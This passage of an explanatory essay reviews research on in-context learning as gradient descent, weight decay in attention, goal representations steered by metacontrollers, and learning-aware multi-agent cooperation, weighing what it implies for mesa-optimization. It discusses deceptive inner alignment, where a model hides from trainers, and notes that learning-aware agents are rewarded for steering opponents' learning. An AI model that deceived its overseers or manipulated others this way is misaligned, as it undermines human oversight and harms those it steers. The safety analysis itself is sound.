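In HYLA, the code selects a small nonlinear network, which can do more than a single matrix. HYLA generalized better to unseen combinations on these abstract reasoning tasks. This supports the idea that the codes matter, at least in small networks and on artificial problems where every part is familiar.

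Choosing a stored operation also differs from mesa-optimization because it involves no search and no internal objective. A network can therefore handle a new task in context without running an optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term.

### Recurrent networks and weight decay

The in-context algorithm from the earlier work doesn't require a Transformer. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, proved that a recurrent network can reproduce linear attention exactly if it can multiply signals together. One set of multiplications combines keys with values, neurons with perfect memory add up the results, other neurons hold the current query, and a final set of multiplications applies the stored matrix to the query. A network with 100 hidden neurons learned this arrangement when trained to imitate a linear attention layer. It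 needed only 14 of the neurons, and their weights closely matched the proof. Another network learned regression from 12 examples in its input and reached a loss of 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the best single step of gradient descent. The formulas for the two predictions were also nearly identical. However, the number of weights in the basic construction grows with the fourth power of the input dimension, compared with the square for attention. Zucchet and colleagues also showed that the GRU, an older recurrent design, cannot implement linear attention in this way, yet it did best of all the designs they compared on the regression task, so good in-context learning is weak evidence that a network uses this particular algorithm.

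Ordinary training settings also shape what attention can learn. Weight decay, a standard technique, steadily shrinks a network's weights. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, studied its effect on attention, where pairs of matrices act only through their product: keys with queries, and values with the output matrix. For two such matrices *A* and *B*, the usual penalty on squared weights is never smaller than the nuclear norm of the product:

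‖*AB*ᵀ‖\* ≤ ½(‖*A*‖² + ‖*B*‖²)

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. If the factors are single numbers, *A* = 4 and *B* = 1 have a product of 4 and a penalty of 8.5, while *A* = *B* = 2 have the same product and a penalty of 4. Training therefore pushes the two factors into balance, where the penalty equals the nuclear norm of their product. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that the gap between the two closes exponentially fast in an idealized form of gradient descent if the weights stay bounded. From then on, weight decay acts as a penalty on the nuclear norm, which tends to remove weak directions and leave a matrix of lower rank. Weight decay on a single matrix can shrink every direction without removing any.

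The researchers found the balance almost fully in place in LLaMA 2, a language model with seven billion weights, and saw similar signs in a pretrained image model. They also trained language models with 125 million weights and varied the weight decay on the attention layers. With decay of 0.1 on the other layers, perplexity was 11.72 with no decay on attention, 11.67 at the common setting of 0.1, and 11.70 at 0.25. A little pressure towards low rank seems to work best, but the differences are barely larger than the variation between training runs. Decay on the other layers mattered more. Raising it from 0 to 0.25, with attention held at 0.1, cut perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52. The matrices that carry out a gradient step in linear attention are low-rank, so weight decay might make such an algorithm easier to learn. Kobayashi and colleagues left the effect of weight decay on in-context learning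 for future research.

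## What do the results imply for AI systems with goals of their own?

Hubinger and colleagues worried about AI systems that plan, act in the world and pursue an objective their makers did not choose. The networks in the 2023 paper only fit a matrix to a short sequence. In the revised version, von Oswald and colleagues call their setup a "concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs" and say that mesa-optimization needs more study outside controlled experiments. The relevance of their results to Hubinger and colleagues' worry depends on why training produced an optimizer and what that optimizer is for.

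### Why training favoured an optimizer

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They thought that producing one in an existing system would probably require an artificial setup designed for the purpose. The 2023 experiments used roughly this kind of setup.

They also had an argument about when training would favour an optimizer. Suppose there are *N* kinds of task, each needing a completely different solution, and training can do a total amount of work *P*. It can spend *f*(*x*) of this on building an optimizer that later does an amount *x* on whichever task comes up, and divide the rest among the *N* kinds. Each task then benefits from:

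(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

If *P* is 100 and the cost *f*(*x*) is *x*², the best *x* is 0.5 for one kind of task and 5 for ten kinds. From twenty kinds upward, it is best to put everything into the optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues warned that the model makes many questionable simplifications, but took the result as a sign that varied tasks favour mesa-optimization.

The 2023 experiments came close to testing both extremes of *N*. The networks learned an optimizer when every sequence had a new matrix, which made *N* effectively unlimited, but the researchers found almost no sign of one when all sequences shared a single matrix, which made *N* 1. The 2019 argument predicts both outcomes, which is the best reason to connect the two papers. The test was still easy, because the sequences suit least squares so well. Von Oswald and colleagues note that training settled on an optimization algorithm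 even though other solutions were available, and explain this partly by how efficiently Transformers can approximate least squares.

An unfinished forum post, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, argues that neural networks should rarely learn explicit optimizers. Optimization repeats a step many times, but a Transformer uses each weight only once per forward pass, so it would have to learn the same step separately in many layers. According to the post, gradient descent would be unlikely to build this structure because each change has to help by itself. Its author at first thought that a paper on in-context gradient descent had refuted this, but later decided it had not, because the result was about simplified one-layer Transformers on very particular problems.

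The deeper networks from 2023 are a better counterexample. A linear attention layer is already close to a gradient step, and each extra layer can bring the prediction closer to the least-squares answer. Training can therefore build the optimizer gradually, because each part is useful as soon as it appears. The objection is more convincing for something like a search through possible chess moves, where attention has no similar built-in step and half of the algorithm may be of little use.

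### Does least squares count as search?

The 2019 definition requires a system to search through candidates and represent an objective explicitly inside itself. A single linear attention layer fits this definition badly because it never computes a candidate matrix or that matrix's error. It multiplies and adds, and its output equals the prediction after one gradient step.

Deeper networks have a better claim to be doing search, since they improve an approximate answer layer by layer, much as training improves the weights, and Hubinger and colleagues count training as search. Even for these networks, calling the process search is partly a matter of choice. The early layers in Proposition 2 approach the solution of *Ax* = *s*, where *s* is the current item and *A* is the matrix that the preconditioning inverts. The same *x* minimizes ½*x*ᵀ*Ax* − *x*ᵀ*s*, so one can describe the same arithmetic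 as solving an equation or searching for a minimum.

Alignment researchers and other forum users had this argument over *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, the 2022 precursor. A forum summary, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, quotes two opposing comments. davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". nostalgebraist found the label "vacuous" for a system that can't adapt to a change of objective, because one can describe any program as maximizing some function.

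The networks' objective is always to reduce the squared error, although each sequence supplies new data to fit. A linear attention layer can't compute a gradient step on the absolute error, because that step depends only on whether each prediction was too high or too low, not on the size of the error. A general-purpose optimizer could take either objective as an input.

Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point about bottle caps, which trivially maximize the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. They also conceded that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. By their definition, the deeper 2023 networks are a borderline case. Davidad's comment is reasonable if it means that training can produce an internal fitting algorithm. But neither his comment nor nostalgebraist's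 objection settles whether such an algorithm could be dangerous.

In another forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, Blaine accepted the 2022 result for one linear layer on linear regression, where the trained layer and gradient descent responded in the same way to small changes in the input. With softmax attention the match was only approximate, and for deeper linear networks the researchers needed a modified algorithm with an extra tuned parameter.

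Blaine also doubted that fitting explains what language models do with examples. A prompt that lists the capitals of France, England and Spain shows a model which kind of question to answer, but doesn't teach it that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If much in-context learning works this way, a least-squares optimizer is a poor guide to it.

### What the internal objective is about

The main argument against reading the 2023 result as a warning is that, under von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis, the mesa-objective "coincides" with the training objective. Both measure the squared error in predicting the next item, but training applies this measure to the whole network, while the internal optimizer applies it to a small linear model. The researchers also show that the algorithm produces the best statistical estimate, given how they generated the data. On such data, a network that does well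 on its internal objective also does well on the training objective.

The fitted matrix exists only in the activations, so it disappears when the sequence ends. The fitting procedure stays in the weights, but it starts afresh on each sequence and has no lasting goal to protect. Its objective measures only how well a matrix fits numbers that have already appeared. That objective doesn't include actions or consequences, so it could not favour gaining resources or hiding from the people who train the network. The deception that Hubinger and colleagues feared requires a system that understands its training objective and has something to gain by waiting, and the 2023 networks have neither feature.

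The results weaken one argument for complacency, that gradient descent would never produce an internal optimizer. They offer little evidence about whether it would produce one with preferences about the world, because they involve least squares on artificial sequences.

The networks' trouble with regression prompts is the result closest to the mismatch that inner alignment is about. They fitted every neighbouring pair, which worked well on the training sequences, but they kept doing so on prompts where many of the pairs were false. The fitting itself still worked, but the internal objective that suited the training data no longer suited the task.

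This is a mild case, in which the harm was a worse prediction, and calling it an inner-alignment failure is an inference from the paper. Von Oswald and colleagues compare the initial rise in error to "early ascent", an effect also seen in language models. The researchers had changed the scoring as well as the data, counting only errors on the *y* values, and the networks still learned something useful.

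The example does show why it helps to know the internal objective. Because the researchers knew it, they could trace the early errors to the false pairs and reduce the damage. Otherwise, they would have seen only that the network did badly at first. MesaNet offers a similar advantage because people wrote its internal objective, although training still determines what each layer fits.

### Reading and steering goals

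The December 2025 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues on temporal abstractions is more directly relevant to goals, because its models learn to predict agents that have goals. A temporal abstraction is a unit of behaviour that lasts many steps, such as "go to the blue square".

The researchers used two navigation tasks. In the grid world, an agent moves one cell at a time on a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. It has to visit certain colours in a set order, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the attempt. In the second task, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant does the same on a four-by-four grid, but must control the forces at its eight joints. A subgoal is one colour for the ant and a fixed pair of colours in the grid world.

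Kobayashi and colleagues recorded expert agents of varying skill on short tasks, then trained models from scratch to predict each next action and, secondarily, the next observation. The recordings included no rewards or goal labels. The researchers used a Transformer for the grid world and Hawk, a simple recurrent design also used in the MesaNet hybrid, for the ant.

Linear probes could read the agent's current subgoal from the grid-world model's residual stream. Their accuracy rose as the agent's moves revealed where it was heading. It also rose over the first few layers and stayed high to the end of the network. The models had learned to infer a goal because it helped them predict the next move.

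To test whether the model used this information, the researchers froze it and learned one matrix *U* for each subgoal, using labelled recordings. The matrix changes the residual stream *e* at a chosen layer:

*e* ← *e* + *Ue*

The model acts like an agent heading for a subgoal when the matrix for that subgoal is switched on. When the researchers switched the matrices on by hand in the right order, the models had a high success rate on tasks that were longer than the training tasks and combined the subgoals in new ways. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because changing the representation changes behaviour over many steps.

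The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, even though probes could also read the subgoal in later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that it takes several layers to turn a subgoal into individual actions, which would explain why a late change has less effect.

### The metacontroller

Hand-labelled subgoals are rarely available, so the researchers built a second network, the metacontroller, to discover useful changes without labels. It is a recurrent hypernetwork that reads the frozen model's residual stream and outputs a matrix *U* at every step. First, an encoder proposes a short code, *c*. A gate, β, then decides how far this proposal replaces the current code, *z*:

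*zₜ* = β*ₜcₜ* + (1 − β*ₜ*)*zₜ₋₁*

Finally, a decoder turns *z* into the matrix. The metacontroller keeps the same code when β is 0 and switches to the new one when β is 1.

During training, the metacontroller has to help the frozen model predict the recorded actions. The encoder receives the whole recording, including future actions, so it could pass those actions to the model through its codes. A penalty prevents this by limiting how much information the codes carry. Sending a subgoal once and holding it uses little information and improves many predictions.

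The researchers did not require the gate to switch rarely, but its values settled near 0 or 1, and the switches lined up with changes of subgoal. They describe the resulting division into subgoals in the ant task as "essentially perfect". The codes also had recognizable meanings, such as going to a particular colour, which stayed the same in new layouts.

This worked only when the base model stayed frozen. When the researchers trained the base model together with the metacontroller, the gate usually switched only once, at the start, although the combined system still minimized its training loss. Ordinary prediction training had produced an internal representation organized by subgoal, which joint training either destroyed or failed to develop.

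### Internal reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a language model by sampling tokens and rewarding good results. Kobayashi and colleagues rewarded an agent only when it completed every subgoal in a sequence. The final grid-world task had six subgoals, while the training tasks had three. Even after pretraining, an agent that sampled one action at a time had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models, therefore had almost no rewards to learn from.

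In internal RL, a policy chooses the codes. The researchers replaced the encoder with this policy, which has access only to the past, and trained it by trial and error while keeping everything else fixed. The base model became part of the policy's environment; the policy observes the model's activations and acts by changing them. Each code stays active until the gate switches, so the policy makes one decision per subgoal instead of one per move.

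The grid world has four subgoals. If the policy picked each equally often and the model always carried out the choice, a random series of six would be correct roughly once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts, which would be often enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

The researchers ran the method 30 times in each environment, with three metacontrollers for each of ten pretrained models, and the typical run reached a high success rate. All the alternatives failed within a million episodes:

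- GRPO applied to the pretrained model's actions
- CompILE, an earlier method for finding subgoals in unlabelled recordings
- a metacontroller that had to switch codes at every step
- a metacontroller trained together with the base model

The version that switched at every step also began with a relatively high success rate but failed to improve, which suggests that finding some successes wasn't enough. Holding a code for longer also makes it easier to work out which decisions earned the reward.

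### Whose goals are they?

The goals in these models came from the agents in the recordings. The models inferred what an agent was trying to do, the researchers or the metacontroller selected a subgoal, and the researchers set the reward. None of the experiments shows a model adopting a goal on its own or keeping one when the situation changes. The experiments also don't establish whether the models reach each colour by searching through routes or by following learned habits, so they don't identify a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense.

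The results support part of an argument that Hubinger and colleagues made about predicting people. They suggested that a system that can reason about human goals might reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself. In the 2025 models, a small linear change turned machinery learned for prediction into a goal-directed policy. The change was deliberate, but it did not require retraining the model. A model can therefore contain much of what it needs to pursue a goal while it is only predicting someone else's behaviour.

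The results offer some hope for safety, because researchers could both read the goal and change it. Kobayashi and colleagues say their results open "a new avenue for model interpretability and control at scale". They contrast metacontrollers with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's activations at one moment into simpler features. Metacontrollers learn by intervening and keep a memory, so they may be better at finding changes that control behaviour over a longer period.

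The paper is also about making agents more capable. Kobayashi and colleagues present learning from rare rewards as a step towards autonomous agents, and propose trying internal RL on reasoning in language models. The codes had clear meanings in tasks the researchers had built out of a few coloured subgoals, but a larger model might use codes that people can't interpret, and a reward for the final result wouldn't make them interpretable. The researchers say that the method's large advantage "must still be taken with care" because the setting was so controlled.

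### Agents that learn about each other

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) studied agents whose goal people specify openly, with each agent maximizing its own reward. Kobayashi shares first authorship with Alexander Meulemans. The main example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Defecting earns a higher reward in any single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary learning agents often end up defecting, partly because each ignores the fact that the other is learning too. A learning-aware agent remembers many games in a row, so it can observe how its opponent changes. The new training rule credits each action with its effect on later games, including what the opponent learns from it. A move that wins now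 but teaches the opponent to defect can therefore count as a loss. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, and they also did well in a harder game that required coordinating actions over time. Each agent was still maximizing only its own reward, and against an opponent that doesn't take learning into account, the same objective rewards an agent for steering the opponent's learning to its own advantage.
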